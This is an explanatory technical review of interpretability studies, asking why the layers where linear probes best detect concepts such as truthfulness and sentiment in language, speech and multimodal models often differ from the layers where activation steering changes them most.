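# Why the layers where a concept is easiest to read are often not the layers where changing it works

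## Reading a concept from a layer and changing it there

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a few dozen processing stages, called layers, before it predicts the next word. Researchers can read a concept from the activations at a chosen layer with a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that detects whether the concept is present, for instance whether a statement is true or a review is positive. They can also steer the model by adding a vector that represents the concept to the activations at a chosen layer, which shifts what the model writes next. Researchers often steer at the layer where the probe is most accurate, but in many experiments steering works better at a different layer.

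In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured how well truthfulness could be read and steered at ten of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions, each with true and false reference answers. They judged the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To steer, they added the vector from the average activation of the false answers to the average activation of the true ones. They measured the steering effect as the change in the answer margin, which is the log-likelihood the model gives the true answer minus the one it gives the likeliest false answer, in nats (natural-logarithm units).

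| Layer | Probe AUROC | Steering effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.309 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 |
| 12 | 0.958 | 0.427 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.194 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.041 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 |

From layer 8 to layer 28, the AUROC stays between 0.931 and 0.960, but the steering effect climbs to 0.455 at layer 10 and then shrinks to about a fortieth of that at layer 28. The AUROC alone therefore gives little reason to prefer layer 10 to layer 28. The steering effect measures a change in the margin, which can leave the model's chosen answer the same, and Sadeghi and Becker did not report how many answers changed.

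### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of several thousand numbers. Every layer takes that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Inside a layer, a set of attention heads working side by side brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write the attention part as

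x(l+1) = x(l) + Σₕ Qₕ · Attₕ(Pₕ · x(l))

where x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, Pₕ maps it into the smaller space of head h, Attₕ mixes in the other tokens, and Qₕ maps the result back to full width. After the last layer, the final output matrix converts the vector at the last token into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next one. Researchers sometimes apply the same matrix early, to a middle layer's vector, to see which words it already favours. They call this the logit lens.

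Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector inserted at layer 10 stays in the stream through to the output unless later layers cancel it. The vector can change the output only through later components that use it, whereas a probe at layer 10 depends only on what the layers up to that point have written. Most explanations of the mismatch between the best layers for reading a concept and for changing it start from this difference.

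A site is a place in this structure where a researcher reads or edits, specified by a layer, a token position, and either the whole stream or a single head. Relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers, is useful for comparing models of different sizes. For example, layer 14 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.44.

### The measurements

Let h be the activation at one site. A linear probe has a weight vector w of the same length and computes the score

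w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples, ones the probe did not train on, whose score falls on the right side of a threshold. AUROC needs no threshold:

AUROC = P(w·h⁺ > w·h⁻)

where h⁺ comes from a random example with the concept and h⁻ from a random example without it.

The mean difference, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, is a direction that can be computed without training a classifier. It is the average activation over examples with the concept minus the average over examples without it. This vector produced the right-hand column of the table.

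Steering replaces h with

h + a‖h‖w

where w is a unit vector (a vector of length 1), ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and a is the strength. With a = 0.1 the push is a tenth as long as the activation itself. The scaling matters because activations differ enormously in length: Sadeghi and Becker found values of about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B at the layers they studied. Other groups scale differently. Li and colleagues multiply by the standard deviation of the activations along the direction, and some add a vector of fixed length. Two sweeps over the layers of one model can therefore disagree simply because "the same strength" meant different things.

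Ablation removes a component where steering adds one. For a unit vector r it replaces h with

h − (h·r)r

after which the activation has no component along r. If the behaviour disappears, the model needed that component, at least on the inputs tested. Steering answers the complementary question of whether more of the component is enough to bring the behaviour about.

Activation patching does not require a direction. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, say "The Eiffel Tower stands in" and "The Colosseum stands in", and copies the activation at one site from the second run into the first. If the model now continues with "Rome", that site held information that later layers use to name the city.

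Any of these edits can also damage the model in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. The usual gauge of this side effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, averaged over a set N of neutral sentences:

K = (1/|N|) Σₓ KL( p₀(·|x) ‖ p_T(·|x) ), with KL(p₀ ‖ p_T) = Σᵥ p₀(v) log( p₀(v) / p_T(v) )

Here p₀ is the model's distribution over the next token v without the edit, and p_T is the distribution with it. K = 0 means that the edit does not change predictions on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker computed K on 200 Wikipedia sentences and compared directions at equal K, so that no direction could do better just by changing predictions more overall. They did not hold K equal across layers. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the allowed K ranged from 0.0004 nats at layer 4 to 0.0062 at layer 28. This weakens the comparison for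 the early layers, but it makes the collapse at the late layers more striking, because the edit had almost no effect on truthfulness even with the largest allowed K.

### Two curves over the layers

These measurements give two curves for each concept in each model. R(l) is the performance of the probe at layer l. S(l) is the largest change in the target behaviour that steering at layer l achieves while K stays under a fixed limit. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents these curves for emotion in models that take text, sound and images.

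S has to measure the model's behaviour, because a probe at a later layer can shift without the behaviour changing as intended. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) steered speech recognisers to try to reduce errors for disadvantaged groups of speakers. In one setting, steering on recordings of male speakers raised the share that the next layer's probe classed as female from 8% to 99.87%, but the recogniser made slightly more word errors than before.

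The probe-best layer is where R peaks, and the steer-best layer is where S peaks. The simplest comparison is the distance between them, in layers or in relative depth. For the LLaMA case, the probe-best layer is 14 and the steer-best layer is 10, a gap of 0.125 in relative depth. This distance is sensitive to sampling noise because probe curves are flat near their peak. Layers 12, 14 and 16 have AUROCs of 0.958, 0.960 and 0.959, and the 95% interval at layer 14 runs from 0.952 to 0.968, so another sample of questions could easily have put the peak at layer 12 or 16.

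Spearman's coefficient compares the whole of both curves by ranking the layers once by R and once by S and measuring how well the rankings agree, from −1 to 1. For Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, Bourrel and colleagues obtained 0.004 when they steered along speaker sex, with the probe peak at index 9 of the 25 recorded states and the steering peak at index 23. For HuBERT, another speech model, and speaker age, they obtained 0.64, with the peaks at 13 and 12. The ten LLaMA layers in the table give 0.55, but this drops to 0.38 without layer 4, which ranks last on both R and S. A fairly high correlation may therefore show only that both curves are low in the first few layers, which are unlikely choices for steering anyway.

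The third comparison is closest to what a practitioner cares about. It is the share of the best available steering effect that one forfeits by steering at the probe-best layer:

loss = 1 − S(probe-best layer) / S(steer-best layer)

At layer 14 of LLaMA, this loss is 27%. It would have been 6% if the probe had peaked at layer 12 and 57% if it had peaked at layer 16, though the three layers' AUROCs differ by at most 0.002. If a researcher picks the best layer for steering and measures its effect on the same data, noise inflates the denominator and the measure overestimates the loss. Measuring the effect on a second held-out set removes this bias.

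### A wrong layer or a wrong vector

Steering at the layer where a probe best detects a concept can fail because that layer is the wrong place to intervene. It can also fail at a suitable layer if the steering vector is wrong, because the vector that best detects a concept is not necessarily the one that best changes it.

The best vector for reading a concept can differ from the best vector for changing it. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is higher by 1 for true statements than for false ones, but it also contains noise, perhaps from sentence length. The second contains only the same noise. The best probe, w = (1, −1), subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and separates the classes perfectly. The mean difference is (1, 0), which is a bad probe if the noise is large. But (1, 0) is the better steering vector because it changes only the number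 that differs between true and false statements, while half of the squared length of (1, −1) lies in a number that has nothing to do with truth.

Real models behave in much this way. Sadeghi and Becker built a family of directions that runs from one kind of vector to the other,

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ sets how far the noise correction reaches. A small λ gives a probe-like vector and a very large λ gives the mean difference. At one middle layer in each of three models, probing worked best with λ near the average within-class variance, and steering worked best with λ at least ten times larger. For truthfulness, the vector at the probing optimum moved the answer margin only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did at the same layer and with the same side effect. In Gemma the mean difference was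 nearly useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.596, and still shifted the margin by 0.56 nats. Sentiment is less clear-cut. The best probes there steered about as well as the mean difference, but when Sadeghi and Becker used the same short texts for both operations, the vector at the average variance fell to 22–54% of it.

A null result from steering at a single layer is hard to interpret. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of learning from context, the experimenters chose layer 9 for steering because probes for every domain were near their best there. They steered with the probe's weights and saw no change in behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the shift faded within a few layers, while steering across a range of layers carried it through to the output. The failure at layer 9 alone is equally consistent with a poorly chosen layer and a poorly chosen vector.

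A fair comparison of layers should compute the vector by the same method at each layer, for instance by taking the mean difference afresh, because the activations at layer 10 and layer 28 encode a concept differently. It should also keep the same limit on K and use a random vector of equal strength as a control, which Wang and colleagues used throughout. A stricter test also searches for the best direction at each layer. The LLaMA data allow a rough version of this, because Sadeghi and Becker also picked the best of six directions per layer on one set of questions and measured its effect on another. On the second set, the effect of the mean difference fell by a factor of about 15 between layer 10 and layer 28 (0.411 to 0.028 nats), while the effect of the best direction fell by a factor of about 8 (0.413 to 0.053). Some of the drop at layer 28 was therefore due to the choice of vector, but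 the larger part remained with a well-chosen vector and was due to the layer itself.

The table's AUROC and steering columns also use different vectors, the best probe vector at each layer for AUROC and the mean difference for steering. This is the right pairing for the practical question, since a researcher who ranks layers by probing would use the best probe available.

### The assumption under test

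Wang and colleagues describe the assumption that the layer where a probe reads a concept most strongly is also the layer where injecting that concept steers best. They say nearly all steering methods tacitly assume this. That slightly overstates the case, since by their own account some of these methods choose the layer by trying several, which doesn't depend on a probe. Others do rely directly on probe accuracy. Li and colleagues use it to rank attention heads, and Chu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models*, use it to rank whole layers.

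LLMGuardrail was designed to keep chat models from producing toxic, biased or false output. For every layer, it trains a linear classifier to predict the target attribute from the activations, then keeps the K layers whose classifiers are most accurate on a validation set, where the user chooses K. It then trains a small add-on module at those layers to remove associations that come from the prompt's topic, and computes the steering vector r from the cleaned activations. At run time, it replaces the activation h with h + β(h·r)r (for r of unit length), which amplifies the part of h that already lies along r. With β = −1, the same formula would remove that part, which is ablation.

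Choosing layers by probe accuracy makes some sense, because steering can't amplify a concept that is absent from the activations. At layer 4 of LLaMA, where the truthfulness probe was weakest, steering also did nothing useful. But Chu and colleagues offered little evidence that probe accuracy finds the best layers among those where the concept is present. They reran their method on Llama2-7b without the selection step, using six layers from the middle of the network. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, the unmodified model gave toxic output 43.57% of the time, the version using middle layers 15.52%, and the full method 13.01%. Choosing layers by probe thus accounted for only about 2.5 points of the 30-point improvement. They also remark that middle layers tend to be the most effective, so both versions may have intervened in much the same region.

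## Layer sweeps of probing and steering in text models

Sadeghi and Becker tested probing and steering for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three instruction-tuned models: LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. In each model they sampled ten layers between one eighth and seven eighths of the depth (layers 4 to 28 of 32 in LLaMA and Qwen, and layers 6 to 42 of 48 in Gemma). In all three models, the best layer for steering came before the best layer for probing for truthfulness, and after it for sentiment. For truthfulness in LLaMA, steering peaked at layer 10 and probing at layer 14.

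### What they ran at each layer

For truthfulness, they computed their directions from the reference answers to 408 TruthfulQA questions and tested the probe on the 2,938 answers to the other 409 questions. They steered the model on those 409 questions, using a prompt that told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

The sentiment experiment used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. The probe read the activation at the end of a review's first 120 words. For steering, the model was given the first 24 words of a held-out review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was measured as how far the edit raised the odds of eight positive next words, such as "great", against eight negative ones, such as "terrible". The steering effects for both concepts are changes in a log ratio, but the sentiment effect is measured on a single next word and the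 other on whole answers, so the shapes of the two curves can be compared but not their sizes.

At every layer they tried six directions: the mean difference and five versions of w_λ, with λ ranging from 0.001 to 100 times the average within-class variance. For each layer, they report the AUROC of the best of the six directions and the steering effect of the mean difference. They steered at six strengths. Since K grows roughly with the square of the strength when the push is small, they interpolated linearly in √K between neighbouring strengths to find the effect at a fixed budget, κ₀. κ₀ is the K that the mean difference produces at a = 0.1, or at a = 0.01 in Gemma, whose activations have much larger norms. Within a layer, all six directions get the same κ₀.

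### Opposite shifts for truthfulness and sentiment

Qwen shows the contrast most clearly.

| Qwen layer | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.874 | 0.063 | 0.880 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 0.916 | 0.196 | 0.920 | 0.229 |
| 10 | 0.932 | 0.269 | 0.943 | 0.364 |
| 12 | 0.938 | 0.308 | 0.960 | 0.460 |
| 14 | 0.961 | 0.600 | 0.964 | 0.589 |
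| 16 | 0.966 | 0.562 | 0.967 | 0.668 |
| 18 | 0.965 | 0.289 | 0.967 | 1.050 |
| 20 | 0.961 | 0.121 | 0.964 | 1.041 |
| 24 | 0.955 | 0.096 | 0.957 | 1.266 |
| 28 | 0.945 | 0.136 | 0.955 | 1.359 |

The AUROC columns for truthfulness and sentiment follow almost the same curve. Both rise until about layer 16 and then fall by at most about 0.02. The steering columns diverge in the middle of the model. The effect on truthfulness peaks at layer 14 and has dropped by four fifths by layer 20, whereas the effect on sentiment more than doubles between layers 14 and 28. The probe results alone would give no reason to steer the two concepts at different layers.

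The next table gives the loss from steering at the probe-best layer in each of the six cases. The last column gives the range of losses across all sampled layers with an AUROC within 0.01 of the peak.

| Concept, model | Probe-best layer (AUROC) | Effect there | Steer-best layer | Effect there | Loss | Loss at layers within 0.01 of the probe peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 14 (0.960) | 0.333 | 10 | 0.455 | 27% | 6–74% |
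| Truthfulness, Qwen | 16 (0.966) | 0.562 | 14 | 0.600 | 6% | 0–80% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 24 (0.971) | 0.381 | 21 | 0.561 | 32% | 0–92% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 14 (0.980) | 0.849 | 28 | 1.135 | 25% | 2–74% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 18 (0.967) | 1.050 | 28 | 1.359 | 23% | 7–66% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 21 (0.978) | 0.732 | 24 | 0.967 | 24% | 0–47% |

In five of the six cases, steering at the layer where the probe does best loses between a quarter and a third of the effect available at the best steering layer, give or take a couple of percentage points. This loss is moderate, and the figures are slightly too high because the same data were used to pick the best steering layer and to measure its effect. The last column is more worrying. Most practitioners would accept a probe that is worse by 0.01 AUROC, yet steering at layers that close to the probe's peak can lose anywhere from none to 92% of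 the effect.

In LLaMA, how well a probe reads truthfulness at a layer is only weakly linked to how well steering works there. At layer 10, the probe's AUROC is 0.946, which means it ranks 5.4% of true–false pairs the wrong way round. At layer 14 the error falls to 4.0%, but the steering effect also falls, from 0.455 to 0.333 nats. At layer 28 steering does almost nothing, yet the probe misranks only 6.3% of pairs.

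The distance between the probing and steering peaks can also be misleading. For sentiment in LLaMA, the peaks are 14 layers apart, the largest gap of the six, but the steering effect is nearly constant from layer 16 onwards. Steering at layer 16, two layers past the probing peak, is almost as effective as steering at the layer 28 peak (1.109 versus 1.135).

The steering measures for sentiment and truthfulness also differ. Sentiment is measured by the odds of a handful of next words, and truthfulness by the likelihood of a whole answer. Late-layer edits may change the next word more easily than a whole sentence, and the sweep results don't distinguish that effect from a difference between the concepts themselves. The three models and two concepts don't give six independent trials, because anything peculiar to Qwen affects both of its rows.

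### Flat probe curves

From three eighths of the depth onwards, AUROC varies by at most 0.04 between layers for each model and concept, so the best layer is hard to identify. For truthfulness in Qwen, the 95% interval is 0.954 to 0.969 at layer 14 and 0.959 to 0.973 at layer 16. The intervals for the best layer and the layer at 0.44 of the depth also overlap in every other case where the two layers differ. The truthfulness intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats the test answers as independent, but TruthfulQA has about seven answers per question.

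A small change in procedure can move the peak. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the probe direction on one half of the held-out data and scored it on the other half, the best layer for sentiment in LLaMA moved from 14 to 16, by a margin of 0.002. The loss would be 2% at layer 16 instead of 25% at layer 14. In Qwen, layers 16 and 18 tie for sentiment to three decimal places, but the loss is 51% at layer 16 and 23% at layer 18.

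Overlapping intervals somewhat exaggerate the uncertainty because every layer is tested on the same answers. A paired comparison, which takes the difference between two layers on each answer, would separate the layers more sharply. Sadeghi and Becker could make paired comparisons between directions within layer 14 of LLaMA, where a gap of 0.0065 AUROC had a standard error of only 0.0023. They could not do the same between layers because the sweep saved no scores for individual answers.

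More data would therefore locate the probe peak more precisely, but it isn't clear that this would help anyone steer. In Gemma, the truthfulness probe scores 0.968 at layer 21 and 0.964 at layer 27, while the steering effect falls twelvefold between those layers, from 0.561 to 0.046. Even if a far larger test confirmed the probe scores exactly, they would still differ by only 0.004.

One might object that AUROC is the wrong scale, since it squeezes everything near 1 together. If the probe scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC converts into the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

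d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This scale has no ceiling. LLaMA's truthfulness probe gives d′ = 2.48 at layer 14 and 2.16 at layer 28, so layer 28 keeps 87% of the separation and 3% of the steering effect. The probe curve is flat on either scale.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) also reports a flat probing curve. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Google model with 26 layers, a trained probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering had no effect at the early layers and worked only at late ones. The concepts were facts and patterns that the model completes with one token, such as the country of a given capital.

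Sadeghi and Becker chose a depth of 0.44 for their main experiments before running the sweep. They justify it partly by noting that probing there comes within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer on average. That depth is also the best for steering truthfulness in Qwen and Gemma, but steering sentiment in Qwen there loses 57% of the effect available at the best layer. Their main question was which direction works best at a given layer, so the choice does little harm to it, but AUROC alone would have supported layer 18 or 20 just as well.

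### Unequal budgets across layers

The steering effects in both tables need a correction before they are compared down a column. Sadeghi and Becker recomputed κ₀, the side effect of the mean difference at a = 0.1, at each layer. The mean-difference sweep therefore pushes activations by the same fraction of their length at every layer, while the side effect on neutral text varies. In LLaMA's truthfulness sweep, this side effect grows about fifteenfold between layers 4 and 28.

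A rough adjustment is possible. For small pushes the steering effect grows in proportion to the strength and K grows with its square, so the effect at a common budget κ is about

S(κ) ≈ S(κ₀) · √(κ/κ₀)

In LLaMA, the budget κ₀ for truthfulness is 0.0013 at layer 14 and 4.8 times that at layer 28. With the smaller budget, the effect at layer 28 would fall from 0.011 to about 0.005 nats, so the late collapse of truthfulness is somewhat worse than the published figures show. Layer 10 still appears to have a larger effect than layer 14. Its lead would vanish only if its budget were 1.9 times layer 14's, and budgets seem to grow with depth, judging by those at either end of the sweep.

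Larger budgets at late layers could explain why those layers appear best for steering sentiment. In Qwen, layer 28 beats layer 18 by 1.359 to 1.050, but a budget 1.7 times larger at layer 28 would account for the whole difference. In LLaMA, the effect at layer 28 is a third larger than at layer 14. If the sentiment budgets grew by the same factor of 4.8 as the truthfulness budgets, the effect at layer 28 would fall to about 0.52 at layer 14's budget, below the 0.849 measured at layer 14. Sadeghi and Becker report how the budget grows with depth only for truthfulness in LLaMA, so the correction for sentiment can't be calculated. The difference between the two concepts is much more certain, because even at 0.52 late steering would keep about 60% of the mid-layer effect on sentiment, against 1 or 2% for truthfulness.

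*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering a model to respond in a chosen language, includes a case where the best layer depends on steering strength. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the mean-difference vector at strength 1 gave a steering score above 80% at early layers. Later layers needed progressively greater strength, and at strength 5 the score peaked around layer 20. Sweeps at strengths 1 and 5 would therefore give different best layers for the same concept, vector and model. A single best layer for steering is meaningful only alongside the strength used to find it.

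### The direction mismatch at almost every layer

A layer can look bad for steering because the vector is bad, so Sadeghi and Becker also checked whether the best probe direction and the best steering direction differ at each layer. They compared the directions whose AUROC was within one standard error of the best with those whose steering effect was within one standard error of the best. The steering group lay further towards the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of ten depths, three models and two concepts. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference had no steering effect.

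The rule is fairly lenient because it allows the two groups to overlap, but they did so in only four of the 59. The grid has only six directions, which limits how precisely the sweep can locate either optimum. Sadeghi and Becker also found the separation at the main layer when they rotated the activation towards the direction instead of adding the direction to it, in the four cases where rotation could reach the budget.

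The choice of steering vector matters for layer sweeps because many people steer with the probe's weights. Between layers 8 and 20 in LLaMA, and between layers 8 and 18 in Qwen, steering truthfulness with the best probe direction had only 16–70% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. At layer 14 of LLaMA, a probe-like vector (λ equal to the average within-class variance) moved the answer margin by 0.07 nats, while the mean difference at layer 10 moved it by 0.455. Using the probe to pick both the layer and the vector would thus have lost about 85% of the effect, compared with 27% for using it to pick only the layer. The vector matters less for sentiment, where the best probe direction had 71–172% of the mean difference's effect across all the layers.

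Steering for truthfulness still worked best at layer 10 in LLaMA, 14 in Qwen and 21 in Gemma when Sadeghi and Becker picked the best of the six directions at each layer. The choice of vector did change how steeply the effect dropped. At layer 20 of Qwen, the selected direction moved the margin by 0.302 nats and the mean difference moved it by 0.125, so the effect fell about twofold from layer 14 to layer 20 with the selected direction and nearly fivefold with the mean difference. In Gemma the selected direction did not help, and at layers 36 and 42 it pushed the answers slightly the wrong way.

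The sweep used different texts for probing and steering. Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both only at their main layer, where this changed the size of the steering effects considerably. Dropping the instruction from the truthfulness prompt cut the effect of the mean difference in Gemma from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. The prompt might also change which layer is best for steering, and no experiment here rules this out.

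### Evidence from other text models

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, also tests both concept detection and steering, at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. A language model writes responses that express a given concept and responses that do not. In head-to-head steering comparisons, the mean difference and ReFT-r1, a method that trains a vector for both tasks, had higher win rates at the earlier layers.

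That fits the truthfulness results, but it is a weak test of whether the best layers for detection and steering differ. Two layers per model are too few to locate the peak of either the detection or the steering curve, and a method's win rate at a layer also depends on how well the rival method does there. Wu and colleagues' better-known conclusion, that better classification does not directly lead to better steering, concerns the choice of method. The detection scores also depend on how token scores are combined into a score for the whole text. *AxBench* scores each text by its highest-scoring token, and when Sadeghi and Becker applied that rule to directions they had fitted at the last token, AUROC dropped by 0.04 to 0.10.

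The best evidence on the other side comes from Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, who tested LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B on multiple-choice questions about five behaviours, among them sycophancy and hallucination. They computed d′ at each of 22 layers, using the positions of the training examples along the mean difference:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(v₊ + v₋))

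where m₊ and v₊ are the mean and variance of those positions for examples with the behaviour, and m₋ and v₋ are the same for examples without it. They then steered at the layer where d′ was highest and compared the gain in accuracy with the gain at the best layer of a full sweep. The median over the 15 pairs of model and behaviour was 83%. When they took the three layers with the highest d′ and let a validation set choose among them, the median rose to 97%. For longer, free-form responses, the three-layer version recovered a median of 90–100%, depending on which tokens supplied the steering vector.

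This result roughly agrees with the sweep above, since a median recovery of 83% is a loss of 17%, and the median loss in the six cases of the earlier table is about 25%. The measures differ, so the closeness may be partly luck. Still, both studies found a similar typical loss from steering at the layer where the concept is easiest to read, and both found much larger losses in some cases. In four of the 15 pairs, Hundia and colleagues' single chosen layer recovered less than 60% of the gain. Hallucination had the lowest recovery in all three models. In LLaMA, steering towards hallucination at the highest-d′ layer raised accuracy, here the share of answers that show the behaviour, from 0.36 to 0.48, while steering at the best layer raised it to 0.80.

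Two features of their design favour agreement between the best layer for reading and the best layer for steering. They read the behaviour along the same vector they steered with, which removes any mismatch between the two directions. They also chose the strength at each layer for the best validation accuracy, with no limit on the side effect, so a layer that needs strong steering is not penalised. However, they picked layers on training and validation data and reported accuracy on a separate test set, which is more reliable than picking and measuring on the same questions. That test set has 50 questions per behaviour, so a difference of 0.02 is one question. For sycophancy in LLaMA, steering at the highest-d′ layer lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82, while steering at the best layer raised it to 0.88, so the two layers differ by three answers.

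## The same comparison in speech, multimodal and diffusion models

The language models in the previous section all read text and learned by predicting the next word. Three studies from 2026 compare reading and steering in other kinds of model. One covers emotion in models that take sound and images as well as text, another covers speaker traits in speech recognisers, and the third covers sentiment and topic in language models that refine a whole passage at once. The best layers for reading and steering are far apart in some of these models and the same in others. Several of the gaps are based on weaker measurements than one would expect from the headline numbers.

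### Emotion in three multimodal models

Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5, which have 28, 32 and 36 layers. Their main dataset has 375 samples, 25 for each emotion (anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness) in each format (text, audio and images). At each layer they averaged the activations over a sample's tokens and trained a linear probe to identify the emotion. They first whitened the activations, rescaling and decorrelating them so that one or two directions don't dominate. A classifier that picked the nearest class average got 24–40% right without whitening and over 90% with it.

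To steer the model, they computed the mean difference in activations between emotional and neutral samples separately at each layer. They removed the difference's components along the two directions in which that layer's activations vary most, then added the result to the activation, scaled to 12% of the activation's length. The model then wrote replies to neutral text prompts, and a separate classifier estimated the probability of each emotion in the replies. The steering effect is the rise in the probability of the target emotion.

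| Model | Probe-best layer (relative depth) | Steer-best layer (relative depth) | Distance in layers | Correlation between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27 (0.96) | 20 (0.71) | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.78) | 15 (0.47) | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.28) | 19 (0.53) | 9 | 0.36 |

The correlation is Pearson's, which measures how close the relation between two curves is to a straight line. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 27 is the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni.

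Wang and colleagues decided in advance that either a correlation below 0.30 or peaks at least five layers apart would count as a mismatch. All three models met only the second criterion. In Qwen, the correlation was 0.36 at the weaker of two steering strengths and 0.45 at the stronger, after which they made peak distance their main criterion. Their rule allowed this, but the two measures support different conclusions. The positive correlations mean that layers where the probe does well also tend to steer somewhat better. Peak distance depends on just two points, and the probing peak moved easily in the text models. The steering peak in Qwen also moves, from layer 18 at the weaker strength to layer 20 at the stronger, and it falls at layer 19 in a later analysis of the same sweep.

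The probing curve for Qwen shows the average accuracy of two probes, one trained on audio and one on images, at classifying the emotion of *text*. They reached about 0.56, compared with 0.20 for guessing. These probes can only do well at layers where emotion is readable and also has a similar direction in the training input and in text. This is a narrower test than whether emotion is readable, so a probe trained and tested on text might peak at a different layer.

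Even on this curve, the probe reaches 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, where steering works best. A researcher who picked the earliest layer with near-peak accuracy would therefore have steered at the right layer. The mismatch matters only to someone who picks the layer with the highest accuracy, which here is the last layer, followed only by the final normalisation and output matrix.

### The 26-fold gap

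Wang and colleagues report that steering at the right layers is about 26 times as strong as steering at the layer where a probe works best. They measured this by steering Qwen towards joy on 30 prompts, with a random vector of the same length as a control.

| Where they steered | Rise in probability of joy | 95% interval | Same strength, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
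| Layer 18 alone | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| Layer 27 alone | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The ratio of 26 is 0.549 divided by 0.021, so it compares four layers with one. Comparing layer 18 alone with layer 27 gives a ratio of about 7, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. Both ratios are unstable because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero. Subtracting the random controls first changes them to roughly 320 and 110. If the true effect at layer 27 were at the top of its interval, layer 18 would be only 1.2 times as effective. The results support only the conclusion that steering at layer 18 probably had some effect and steering at layer 27 had no measurable effect.

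Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the position of the layers rather than their number. However, moving from layer 27 to layer 18 raises the effect by 0.131, and adding the three other layers raises it by a further 0.397, so three quarters of the difference came with the extra layers. The comparison has no run with four late layers, which would have separated the two factors. Wang and colleagues also steered 12 selected pairs of layers, and the strongest pairs came from layers 14, 18 and 22, which is some evidence that position matters when the number of layers is fixed.

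The full sweep is better evidence than the headline comparison. Wang and colleagues generated 16,800 texts, covering each of Qwen's 28 layers with three emotions, two strengths, five random seeds and 20 prompts. The effect was near zero in layers 0–5 and 25–27 and peaked at layer 18 for joy (0.194), layer 17 for anger (0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (0.040). Joy accounts for most of this result. The anger and sadness peaks are no larger than the shifts that random vectors caused in the 30-prompt test, and at the weaker strength sadness has another peak at layer 5. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged texts from the four-layer version, joy rose by 0.246, but anger rose by only 0.024 and sadness by 0.023.

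The sweep also did not keep the side effect of steering equal across layers. Steering four layers towards joy raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.62 to 8.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by about 0.40 nats. Sadeghi and Becker kept the KL divergence under 0.007 nats when they steered truthfulness in LLaMA. The two measures differ, but the emotion experiments clearly disturbed the model far more.

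### A steering band shared by three models

Wang and colleagues note that the layers where probes work best are spread over most of the network, while the layers where steering works best fall between 0.47 and 0.71 of the depth (0.48 and 0.74 on their scale, which divides by the number of the last layer). They call this band an architectural invariant and recommend steering there without consulting a probe, though they also say it is a regularity that depends on the architecture, not a universal law.

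Three models are too few to establish such a rule. If steering peaks landed anywhere in the network at random, three of them would fall this close together roughly 15% of the time. The chance is higher if steering rarely works in the first and last few layers of any model, as in the Qwen sweep. The band's edges are also set by the Qwen and Phi-4 peaks, so its width is just the distance between those two peaks.

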